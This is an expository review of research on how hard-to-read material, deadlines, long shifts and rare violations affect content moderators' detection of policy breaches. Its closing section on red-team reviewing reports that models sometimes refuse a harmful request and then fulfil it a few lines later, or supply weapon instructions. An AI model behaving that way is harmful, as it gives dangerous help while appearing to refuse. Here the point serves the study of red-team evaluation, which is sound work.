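Counting correct answers can hide a change in how readily people accept arguments, so *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) separately measured how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones (discriminability). In the study, 76 students judged whether the conclusions of 64 short arguments followed from their premises. People tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, such as "birds have feathers and penguins have feathers, so penguins are birds". If disfluency makes people distrust their first impressions, it should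 weaken this tendency.

The hard font did not reliably make students more careful, and students who read it were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Their discriminability was 0.51, against 0.92 for students with the easy font, on a version of d′ that allows the distributions for valid and invalid arguments to have different spreads. Given one valid and one invalid argument, students would pick the valid one about 64% of the time with the hard font and 74% with the easy font. Trippas and colleagues suggest that difficulty, like time pressure, uses up the resources people need for reasoning. This is one modest experiment, and other researchers have found that hard fonts make no difference to how people judge such arguments. But the task resembles policy review, because students had to apply a strict rule and ignore what seemed right.

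Proofreading is closer still to policy review, since proofreaders search a text for things that break rules. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* (Cui and Liu, 2022) describes an experiment by Cushing and Bodner with Sans Forgetica, a font with gaps in its letters that was designed to aid memory. The font made people worse at finding typos and didn't help them find errors of grammar or word choice. People may have missed typos because the broken letters hid misspellings. Errors of grammar or word choice are a better comparison for policy violations, because a person can read every word correctly and still miss them. If a harder font made people read more carefully, it should have helped them find these errors.

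### Memory and motivation

Teachers first became interested in hard-to-read fonts as a way to help students remember what they read. Remembering a text is different from checking it, but if making text harder to read led people to process it more deeply, they should remember more of it.

Difficult text does not, on average, make readers more careful. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined 25 articles with 3,135 participants and, as Cui and Liu report, found an effect on recall of −0.01 standard deviations. People took longer to read the hard text and were less confident that they had learned it. Critics later found errors in the coding and the effect sizes, so the exact figure is uncertain. An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Harder-to-Read mean Better-to-Learn?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016), found that difficulty impaired learning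 by 0.36 standard deviations.

Hard-to-read text improves memory in some experiments with single words. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* (Geller, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 216 students, who judged whether strings of letters were real words. Heavy blur reduced the odds of a correct judgement by about two thirds, but students were better at recognising the heavily blurred words in a surprise test afterwards. Mild blur had neither effect. A reviewer could therefore remember a blurred post unusually well and still have judged it badly.

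Geller and colleagues also used response times to examine why memory improved. If people notice that a word is hard to read and decide to think more, even mild blur should delay the slowest responses more than the rest. But mild blur delayed responses by only 10 to 16 milliseconds, with no extra delay in the slowest ones. Heavy blur delayed typical responses by about a tenth of a second and the slowest ones by more. Geller and colleagues conclude that a deliberate reaction to difficulty can't be the whole explanation, and that the work of recognising the word probably contributes.

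They also note that the memory benefit tends to disappear when people expect a test, perhaps because those people already process every word deeply. Reviewers' job is already to read carefully, so difficult text may likewise do little to make them more careful.

Readers may find longer texts less engaging and more tedious. Tietz, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Demotivated, but still attentive*, asked 151 people, nearly all students, to read a 2,780-word science article in an easy, mildly difficult or very difficult font. The researchers expected the mildly difficult font to keep readers focused on the text and the very difficult one to make their minds wander.

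The font had no detectable effect on mind wandering, which readers reported 33%, 35% and 37% of the times they were asked. Comprehension didn't change reliably either, although scores fell slightly, from 56% to 52% to 50%. Readers' motivation clearly fell, from 4.3 to 3.9 to 3.6 on a six-point scale. They finished one article without obvious harm, but moderators read difficult posts for much longer.

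### Mild difficulty, costly decoding and short deadlines

The two hypotheses differ on when difficulty should help. The table compares their predictions with the closest evidence, none of which comes from professional reviewers.

| Condition | If difficulty warns the reader | If decoding takes attention from checking | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disfluency, plenty of time | Closer checking and higher d′ | Little change | No benefit on maths problems (Meyer and colleagues) or comprehension (Tietz and colleagues) |
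| Costly decoding | Closer checking, if the reader can still make out the item | Less checking and lower d′ | Lower discriminability for arguments (Trippas and colleagues) |
| Tight time limit | The benefit shrinks, because there is no time for a second look | The loss grows | Blurred words harder to recall after a brief display (Yue and colleagues) |

Yue, Castel and Bjork (2013) showed people lists of clear and blurred words in *When Disfluency Is—and Is Not—a Desirable Difficulty*. When each word appeared only briefly, people recalled the clear words better. This result doesn't distinguish the hypotheses well, because both predict that difficulty helps less under time pressure, and people may have failed to read some of the blurred words. Mild disfluency with plenty of time is a better test, because only the warning hypothesis predicts an improvement, but there is little sign of an improvement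 so far.

Both hypotheses could still be partly right. Difficulty might prompt a second look when readers notice it and have enough time and attention to act on it, but impair checking once decoding the text uses up both. Detection would then rise slightly with mild difficulty and fall as difficulty increased. This is untested, because none of these experiments varied both difficulty and time in a task where people looked for violations. Tietz and colleagues tested a similar idea for mind wandering and found no such pattern. A simpler reading of the evidence is that difficulty has almost no effect when it is mild and is harmful when it is severe.

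Even if mild difficulty prompts readers to look again, moderators may not benefit. Song and Schwarz expect the effect to disappear when readers blame the difficulty on the presentation, because the difficulty is then no evidence about whether their first answer is right. A student who meets one oddly printed question may wonder what is wrong with it, but a moderator viewing her fiftieth blurred screenshot of the day knows that the blur is what makes it hard to read.

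## Time limits, long shifts and rare violations

Reviewers usually work under time limits, for hours at a time, on queues that mostly contain acceptable items. Each of these conditions can lower detection even when the material is clear. Some may also make detection drop more when material is hard to decode, in which case a reviewer who copes well with noisy clips in a short test could miss many more violations during a real shift.

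### Time limits

Suppose a reviewer has 30 seconds for each clip. Decoding a clear clip takes her 8 seconds and leaves 22 for checking, but a noisy clip takes 22 seconds to decode and leaves only 8. She spends 30 seconds on both, so her manager can't tell from the handling times that she cut the noisy clip's check short.

The effect of those 14 seconds depends on how quickly she finds violations once she starts checking. Researchers who study industrial inspection often assume that the chance of finding a fault within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time it takes to find one. The table applies this formula to policy checking, with an invented τ of 10 seconds.

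| Time limit | Time left for checking (clear → noisy) | Violations found, if decoded (clear → noisy) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 22 s → 8 s | 89% → 55% |
| 60 seconds | 52 s → 38 s | 99% → 98% |

The noise lowers detection by 34 percentage points under the short limit and by less than two under the long one. The example assumes that the reviewer finishes decoding before she starts checking and then uses all the remaining time. A real reviewer might notice a threat while still working out the words, or stop early because the clip seems harmless. If she has a daily quota rather than a limit per item, she can save time on easy clips and use it on hard ones, as long as there are enough easy clips.

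People trade accuracy for speed in laboratory searches. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who seldom saw a target got into the habit of responding quickly, but caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last response. Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe found in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009) that allowing corrections did not solve the problem in harder searches, such as simulated baggage X-rays. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help them find rare targets either, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. More time presumably helps only if people use it to look again.

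None of these experiments compared clear and degraded material under different time limits. Yue and colleagues came closer by briefly displaying blurred words, but they tested memory. We can therefore only infer that a deadline makes noise more harmful to policy checking, though the inference is fairly safe if decoding really does take time away from checking.

### Long shifts

People who watch for occasional signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth first studied it in the laboratory in the 1940s, after radar operators missed rare events near the ends of their shifts. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for up to two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein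 and Feltmate (2025) note that a telephone call or a half-hour break could restore detection, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Degraded images can make the decline much faster. In *Visual Sustained Attention* (1983), Keith Nuechterlein, Raja Parasuraman and Dong Jiang showed people a series of blurred digits and asked them to respond to each zero. Their ability to tell zeros from other digits fell within about the first five minutes. This is good evidence that decoding gets worse when people have to keep doing it, but recognising a zero involves almost no checking.

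*Sensing, assessing, and augmenting threat detection* describes a later experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, with a task more like a moderator's. People watched videos of a hand reaching for a gun or a hairdryer and had to report the rare cases in which the hand grasped the gun to fire it in a particular direction. They were highly accurate throughout the 22 minutes when the videos were clear, but detected fewer threats as time went on when the videos were heavily degraded. However, the viewers had only one simple rule to apply, and 22 minutes is a small part of a working day.

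One explanation of the vigilance decrement is that watching exhausts a limited supply of mental resources. Another is that watching is dull, so attention wanders. The results with degraded images fit exhaustion better, because degraded images take more work but are hardly duller than clear ones. However, people may also let their minds wander because a task has become unpleasantly hard. Klein and Feltmate think there is some truth in each of the main explanations and that several causes often operate at once.

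Researchers also disagree about whether watchers lose discriminability or just become more reluctant to respond. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, Judi See and colleagues found that discriminability fell in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek objected in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016) that greater reluctance to respond can look like a loss of discriminability when people make almost no false alarms.

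In an invented example, a reviewer starts her shift detecting 80% of threats and wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless clips, which gives a d′ of 3.93. Later she becomes more cautious but no worse at telling threats from other talk, so she detects 60% of threats and wrongly flags about 0.01% of harmless clips. If her manager tests her with 500 harmless clips in each period, she will probably flag none of them in either. The usual correction for zero false flags then puts both false-flag rates at about 0.1%, so her measured d′ falls from 3.93 to 3.34 even though her real d′ hasn't changed.

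Thomson and colleagues tested their objection by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. They also included similar words, for animals without four legs, so that people would make more false alarms. Comparing responses to the two kinds of words showed that people had become more cautious but no less able to tell them apart. This task is closer to policy review than watching a clock is, since people must read a word and apply a rule to its meaning.

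Other evidence suggests that discriminability does sometimes fall. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani reported in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) that watchers became less sensitive and more cautious, and had more lapses in which they failed to respond. Klein and Feltmate conclude that it would be wrong to dismiss losses of discriminability altogether. MacLean, Aichele and colleagues say in *Interactions between Endogenous and Exogenous Attention during Vigilance* (2009) that such losses occur when targets are perceptually hard to distinguish, which would include many blurred images.

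The work of most reviewers differs from these experiments in ways that may protect them. Parasuraman's analysis of the earlier literature found that discriminability fell only when at least one item arrived every 2.5 seconds and people had to compare each item with a standard held in memory. Policy reviewers often hold a rule in memory but usually spend longer on each item. An analysis by See and colleagues found declines in a wider range of tasks, but only three of its 138 conditions combined slow presentation, a remembered standard and symbols such as letters or digits.

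The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when a signal stays in view. A post stays on the screen until the reviewer makes a decision, and she can replay a recording. But a violation in a live stream can pass before the moderator notices it, so the vigilance experiments are probably a better guide to her work.

### Rare violations

Reviewers may also miss violations because they see so few of them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, an increase known as the low-prevalence effect. They were also much quicker to say that no tool was there.

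Like novices, trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screened luggage. Players found 92% of illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

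When targets are rare, people could miss them because they stop searching too soon or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people never looked at the target in 76% of misses. This suggests they usually stopped too soon.

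Becker and colleagues then tested whether the effect disappears when people can't stop early. They asked 193 people online to look for a letter among similar shapes, either in still displays or in a continuous stream of moving ones, where they couldn't answer "absent" and move on. Rarity lowered detection by about as much in the stream as in the still displays. In a second experiment, people looked for two letters at once, one common and one rare, and were worse at finding the rare one. Stopping early should have affected both letters. Becker and colleagues suggest that a rare target needs to stand out more before people attend to it.

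Mind wandering may also help explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the models that best predicted misses left out prevalence. But these models were only slightly better than the others, and other analyses still found a direct effect of prevalence. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the prevalence effect. The study didn't control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

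A reviewer who expects few violations may be right to want more evidence. If a miss is k times as bad as a false flag and p is the prevalence, signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total harm:

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d′

The table uses the d′ values from the earlier example, 2.12 for clear recordings and 1.53 for noisy ones, and assumes that a miss is four times as bad as a false flag.

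| Prevalence | Detection rate, clear recordings | Detection rate, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 59% |
| 1% | 33% | 9% |

At 10% prevalence, noise makes this ideal reviewer miss about a fifth of the threats she would otherwise have detected. At 1%, it makes her miss nearly three quarters of them, because weak evidence can rarely outweigh a strong expectation that the clip is harmless. People usually adjust their criterion less than they should according to the formula, so real losses would probably be smaller. A platform that considers 9% unacceptable must think a miss is more than four times as bad as a false flag, and it should tell reviewers so.

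This calculation is only an inference. Wolfe and colleagues used a noisy background in every display of photographs, so their results can't show whether noise and rarity worsen each other's effects.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect when the boundaries of a category are vague. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked people to decide whether research proposals were ethical. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject ambiguous ones they would previously have accepted. A moderator who rarely sees serious harassment might similarly start to flag mild rudeness. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback helps explain these different effects of rarity. Low prevalence is probably more likely to cause misses when a violation is hard to find, and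 false flags when the reviewer sees the item clearly but the rule is vague.

### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that after making many choices, people choose worse or put less effort into choosing. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which can occur when people watch a screen for hours and make few decisions. A reviewer with decision fatigue might understand every post correctly and then choose whichever verdict takes the least thought.

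Several field studies report patterns that fit this idea. In the best-known one, judges granted parole more often in the morning and after food breaks. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* (Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes other research in which loan officers approved fewer loans around midday and late in the afternoon, and doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids as the day went on. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline, which is work more like policy review. The nurses tended to make more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break.

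Doctors also say they recognise decision fatigue. Schiessl and colleagues interviewed 19 intensive care physicians in Germany, and one described reading the same sentence repeatedly in the evening without taking it in. But people can feel exhausted without making worse decisions, and the statistical evidence is mixed. Schiessl and colleagues cite a review of 82 healthcare studies, where only 45% of the studies that measured decision fatigue quantitatively found a significant association.

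Cases often differ by time of day, which makes many of the positive results on decision fatigue hard to interpret. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* by comparing nurses who took calls from the same pool of patients at the same time. Their data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses at a Swedish medical helpline, and they fixed their methods before they had access to it. The main tests used subsets of 2,779 to 9,648 calls.

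In the early afternoon, some nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had handled about 26 calls, while others had been there for 0.6 hours and had handled about four. Andersson and colleagues expected the nurses who had worked longer to rate calls as more urgent and to rely more on the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint. Their urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, and their odds of choosing the usual rating were only 7% higher, which is well within the range of chance. When the researchers compared calls just before and just after a break, both differences were small and opposite to the prediction. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

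In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this probably reflects differences in who calls and which clinics are open, but a researcher who looked only at the time of day could easily have attributed it to decision fatigue.

This is much better evidence than a comparison of mornings and evenings, and it makes a large, general effect of decision fatigue unlikely. But Andersson and colleagues didn't know the correct rating for each call, so they couldn't measure detection or discriminability. A tired nurse who rated some serious calls too low and some trivial ones too high could have the same average rating as a rested nurse. The nurses also had software to guide their decisions and handled only about 21 calls in a typical shift.

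None of these field studies compared clear with degraded material, so we don't know whether material that is hard to decode causes decision fatigue or makes it worse. A platform could find out by giving clear and degraded seeded items, at the same hour, to moderators starting their shifts and to others finishing theirs. Without seeded items, it could easily mistake a change in what people post at night for a change in how well its moderators perform.

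## Content moderation with blurred, noisy or unfamiliar material

Facebook moderators told Max Fisher of the New York Times that they felt pressure to review about a thousand posts a day, with eight to ten seconds for most posts and longer for videos. Fisher also obtained more than 1,400 pages of the company's internal rules for his article, *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2018).

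A moderator who reviews a thousand posts in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, so the 30-second limit in the earlier example of the noisy clip was fairly realistic. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies online platforms, estimates that moderators review about 700 to 2,000 items a day, which allows 14 to 41 seconds for each. Paul Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) describes 15,000 people reviewing three million items a day for Facebook, or only 200 per person. The estimates probably differ because a moderator can dismiss a spam photo at a glance but may have to pause and rewind a violent video several times. These averages don't show whether moderators get extra time for a muffled recording.

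Nobody can keep 1,400 pages of rules in mind during a 29-second review. According to a 2025 article in The Conversation about moderators' working conditions, moderators reduce long guidelines to a short list of clear violations. This is a sensible way to make checking easier, and it may leave more attention for decoding a difficult item. But moderators who work from a short list will miss violations that aren't on it, even when the material is clear, and they may forget exceptions that make a post acceptable.

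Barrett also repeats Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's admission that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. That figure combines missed violations with false flags and doesn't separate clear from difficult material, so we can't use it to measure how much the difficulty impaired detection.

### Blurring images on purpose

Some platforms let moderators blur disturbing images to protect themselves. Tests of this practice come closest to a direct experiment on degraded material, because researchers make the images harder to see and then measure how well people judge them.

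Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, asked how little of an image a reviewer needs to see to identify it as objectionable. They built a blurring tool and planned an experiment, but tried it out only on harmless images. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, then ran the full experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker sorted nine images (three sexual, three violent and three safe) into "sex and nudity", "graphic content", "safe for general audiences" or "other".

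The researchers sought 100 responses for each of six versions of the task. One version showed the original images. Two had a fixed blur, one medium and one strong (Gaussian filters with standard deviations of 7 and 14). The other three started with the strong blur, and each let workers lift it in a different way: with a slider, by clicking on a region, or by hovering the mouse over it. Afterwards, workers said how they would feel if this were their job.

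| Version | Accuracy compared with original images | Workers who would feel burned out |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 32% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 16% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 46% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 21% |

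Strong fixed blur caused two or three extra mistakes in every nine images. Workers who could lift the blur did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who saw the originals. Das and colleagues recommend letting workers lift the blur by hovering, because this preserved accuracy and workers reported significantly less emotional exhaustion than with the original images. Clicking to reveal regions seems to have been tiresome, which may explain why that version had the highest burnout figure in the table. Most other measures of wellbeing showed no clear difference between versions.

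Workers took about the same time in every version, including those with fixed blur. We would expect this if accuracy was data-limited, meaning that looking for longer would not have revealed anything more. Or the workers may not have wanted to spend longer on the task, since they earned a fixed sum for it.

The results are good evidence that blur makes images harder to decode, but they provide little evidence about whether it takes attention away from checking images against a rule. Recognising nudity or gore involves hardly any such checking. Workers also decided whether each image should be allowed on Facebook, but they used their own judgement rather than a written policy. The accuracy score also counts a worker as wrong if she mistakes gore for nudity, even though she would probably have flagged the image. The loss in detection could therefore be smaller than the loss in accuracy.

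### Real moderators and distress

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested greyscale and blur with Google's own moderators and review queues. The 76 moderators in the greyscale test and 37 in the blur test reviewed ordinary images for two weeks, then altered ones for two more. Greyscale improved moderators' positive mood, while blur worsened it and irritated them.

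These moderators could also lift the blur by hovering over an image, like the workers who did so well in the experiment by Das and colleagues. The results may differ because the Google moderators had to do this for two weeks, while the online workers saw nine images. The extra mouse movement could become very annoying after several thousand images. The Google test also compared an earlier fortnight with a later one, so some of the change in mood could have had other causes.

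Accounts conflict on how blur affected the Google moderators' accuracy. Das and colleagues cite the test as support for their finding that fixed blur lowers accuracy. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says that blur in the test improved mood without compromising performance.

Blurring may not protect moderators from distress. In a later simulation, 309 online workers judged 32 images against rules modelled on Facebook's, and the experimenters randomly gave them original, greyscale or blurred versions. Neither greyscale nor blurring reduced anxiety, low mood or unwanted memories of the images. Workers who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, so they may have pictured roughly what the blur was hiding.

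Blur hardly affected detection in this simulation. Of 14 clear violations, workers found an average of 13.56 in the original images, 13.45 in the blurred ones and 13.43 in the greyscale ones. However, the design left almost no room for detection to fall. When people couldn't identify a blurred image, the experimenters had replaced it or reduced the blur. They had selected the 14 violations because nearly everyone agreed about them in every format, and they excluded workers who missed more than three.

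In a second simulation, 365 workers chose their own format, and 70% chose the original images. About half of those workers said they wanted to judge accurately. People given a choice may therefore avoid degraded material if they think it will cause mistakes, even if the originals are more upsetting.

Findings for video are similar. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on six ways of reducing distress, in which 280 online workers watched videos of car crashes. Negative emotions still rose significantly when the videos were blurred or grey, but not when software made them look like cartoons. In separate interviews with seven people, participants associated both blur and cartoons with lower accuracy, and blur with tired eyes as well.

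### Softening hateful text

Blurring makes text unreadable, so Park and colleagues altered the words instead. They asked 80 Korean speakers to delete or keep each of 100 news comments, half of which were hateful. Only 11 participants had any experience as moderators, mostly from running online communities rather than paid work.

The participants worked in four groups of 20. The first group saw the original comments, with the target and any offensive phrase marked. The second group saw a grey cover over the target. The third group saw milder paraphrases of the offensive phrases, written by a language model. The fourth group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original wording. The researchers also marked and paraphrased words in the harmless comments so that the markings would not give away the answer.

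Park and colleagues report accuracy and detection rates but not false-flag rates. Because exactly half the comments were hateful, we can calculate the false-flag rates from the other two, then estimate d′ and c for each group.

| Comments shown | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-flag rate | d′ | c | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 62% | about 4% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 10.8 s |
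| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | about 4% | 1.9 | 0.8 | 10.9 s |
| Offensive phrases softened | 80% | 67% | about 7% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 15.7 s |
| Both, with originals available | 79% | 71% | about 13% | 1.7 | 0.3 | 15.1 s |

The groups that saw softened phrases detected slightly more hate speech, which Park and colleagues attribute partly to more thoughtful reading. Some participants in these groups said they judged the whole comment rather than looking for rude words, which is what the disfluency hypothesis predicts.

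But the extra detections came with extra false flags. A lower criterion explains this better than improved judgement, since d′ was no higher in either group than in the group that saw the originals. One participant who could click to reveal hidden targets said that doing so made the targets feel more emphasized and dramatic, which might make a person readier to delete a comment.

None of these differences in detection is statistically reliable. With 20 people per group and large differences between individuals, the true effect of the full system on detection could plausibly be anything from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 26. "No loss of accuracy" here means only that the experiment found no loss.

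The effect on time is much clearer. The two groups that read softened phrases took about 40% longer than the group that read the originals. They had no quota, so they could take the extra time. A moderator who reviews a thousand posts a day would need five more seconds per post, or nearly an hour and a half per shift. If she didn't have that time, she might skip the careful reading that made up for the altered text.

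As with images, it is doubtful that softening comments protects the people who read them. People rated softened comments as less hateful, and three quarters of the group that saw only softened phrases said this protected their wellbeing. Yet all four groups finished in a similarly bad mood and about equally tired.

### Protective blur and accidental damage

A moderator who turns on a blur tool knows why the image is blurred and can usually restore the original. When a user uploads a screenshot that has been copied several times, the missing details may be impossible to recover. The results for fixed blur are therefore a better guide to accidental damage than the results for blur that workers could remove, although real uploads may be more or less blurred than the images in the experiment.

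If a reviewer knows that blur affects the whole queue, it is unlikely to prompt her to look again. Accidental damage to a single item might, but only if she notices it. A crackle on a recording may remove the word "not" and leave a sentence that sounds complete, whereas a grey cover at least shows her that something is missing.

The protective experiments also mostly used questions that people can answer from coarse features. Das and colleagues removed ambiguous images from their collection, and large areas of skin or blood remain recognisable after considerable blurring. Many policies depend on smaller details. A moderator may have to read the badge on a uniform to tell whether a video praises a banned group, or notice a hospital bed to apply the exception for childbirth. Blur could easily hide the evidence for an exception while leaving the graphic content obvious, which would cause false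 flags rather than misses.

For audio, the listening experiments described earlier are a closer comparison than blurred pictures. One difference is that a moderator can replay a clip, which uses some of her 29 seconds.

### Unfamiliar dialects, slang and spelling

Many posts are clear to some moderators and hard for others to understand. A reviewer from Cairo may struggle with a joke in Moroccan Arabic that a reviewer from Casablanca understands at once. The Cairo reviewer may lack the knowledge to understand the joke, or may understand it only with effort that leaves less attention for applying the rule. Both would lower her detection rate, but cognitive load theory is about the second.

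Altered spelling mainly adds effort, because the reader usually knows the words. Keith Rayner, Sarah White, Rebecca Johnson and Simon Liversedge measured how much it slows reading in *Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres* (2006). College students read ordinary sentences at about 255 words a minute and sentences with jumbled letters at between 163 and 227, depending on the kind of jumbling. At the slowest of those speeds, a 60-word post would take 22 seconds to read instead of 14. A moderator with 29 seconds would have about 7 seconds left for checking instead of 15. The students had no rule to apply, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would miss violations.

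Slang is more often a problem of knowledge, and a post can feel easy to review even when the reviewer misunderstands it. A reviewer who doesn't know that an ordinary-looking word is a local insult will read the post quickly, find nothing wrong and confidently approve it. More time wouldn't help unless something prompted her to look the word up.

In mixed-language posts, a bilingual moderator may take longer to follow a sentence that switches between languages, even if they know every word. A moderator who knows only one of the languages has to guess at the parts written in the other.

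Lack of knowledge can cause false flags as well as misses. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked online workers to rate tweets written in African American English. Workers who had been told about the dialect were less likely to call the tweets offensive. The information didn't make the tweets easier to read, so it probably changed how workers interpreted them. However, the experiment had no agreed correct verdicts, so some workers may just have become more reluctant to flag.

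Detection also depends on what moderators do with posts they can't read. One moderator told Fisher that the rule was to approve a post if nobody available could read its language. Under that rule, moderators detect none of the violations in such posts, however attentive they are. Removing every unreadable post would catch all the violations but also delete all the harmless posts.

### What platforms report about languages

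Error rates for human reviewers are hard to find by language. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. They must also report how many human moderators they have for each of those languages, but not how accurate those moderators are. The breakdown doesn't cover dialects, or languages such as Arabic and Turkish that many people in Europe use.

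In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), a report Meta commissioned, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility concluded that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic content at a higher rate than Hebrew content. One possible reason was that Meta hadn't sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect, which would be a lack of knowledge rather than cognitive load. Software also contributed to the removals, so the difference in rates isn't a measure of human error.

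Mona Elswah's interviews with moderators for *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) suggest the same problem. Elswah, of the technology policy nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes moderators reviewing posts from across the Arab world, including some in dialects they didn't know well. Moderators are well placed to say which posts confuse them, but they can't report violations they never noticed.

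The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, provides detailed examples rather than rates. Its *Reclaiming Arabic Words* decision (2022) concerned an Instagram post that listed insults for gay and effeminate men in order to reclaim them. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal and then removed it again after another report, even though the rules allow people to discuss slurs in this way. The Board noted that Meta's guidance for moderators was in English and recommended translating it into Arabic. Checking Arabic posts against English rules could add to a moderator's cognitive load even when she understands every word of the post, because she also has to interpret the rules in another language.

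The Board's *Knin Cartoon* decision (2022) is a reason not to blame language for every mistake. About 40 Croatian-speaking moderators decided that a Facebook post didn't break the rules, although it used an altered cartoon to portray Serbs as rats. They knew the language, and it's unlikely that all of them were too busy to notice the rats. The Board suggested that they thought the policy required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. If so, they understood the post and checked it against the policy, but were wrong about what the policy required.

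The Board chooses cases because they are important or difficult, so we can't infer from them how often any of these mistakes happens. To measure that, a platform could take violations that its moderators reliably catch in their own dialect and have native speakers write equivalents in another. It could then vary whether moderators had extra time and whether they had a glossary. If extra time alone restored detection, the moderators knew enough but were overloaded. If only the glossary helped, they probably lacked knowledge, although a glossary also saves some effort. Asking moderators to translate each post afterwards would help separate these causes, because a moderator who passed a violation but translates it correctly knew the vocabulary and failed to check the post properly.

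## Red-team transcripts, agent logs and model reasoning

Someone who reviews an AI system's answer may have to decide both whether it broke the policy and whether it would have helped a person who wanted to cause harm. A moderator can often recognise a racist insult without special training, but a red-team reviewer may have to assess a page of chemistry, and she can't tell whether it is dangerous unless she can tell whether it is correct.

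### Judging a single answer

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts for testing language models. The interviewees often found it hard to decide whether an answer was harmful. A model may refuse a request and then fulfil it a few lines later, or mix harmless and harmful fragments in one answer. It may also answer a question about building a bomb with inaccurate or fictional instructions that endanger nobody.

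Whether the fictional instructions are a violation depends on the rule. Suppose a model goes along with 100 dangerous requests, but only 40 of its answers would work (the numbers are invented). A reviewer who knows no chemistry flags all 100. If the policy bans going along with such requests, she has made no mistakes. If it bans only real help, she has caught every violation but also flagged all 60 useless answers, a false-flag rate of 100%. She lacks the knowledge to apply the narrower rule, so concentrating harder won't help her.

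One interviewee said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming. At Google, by contrast, Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals rate the conversations about medicine and fact-checkers rate those about public affairs.

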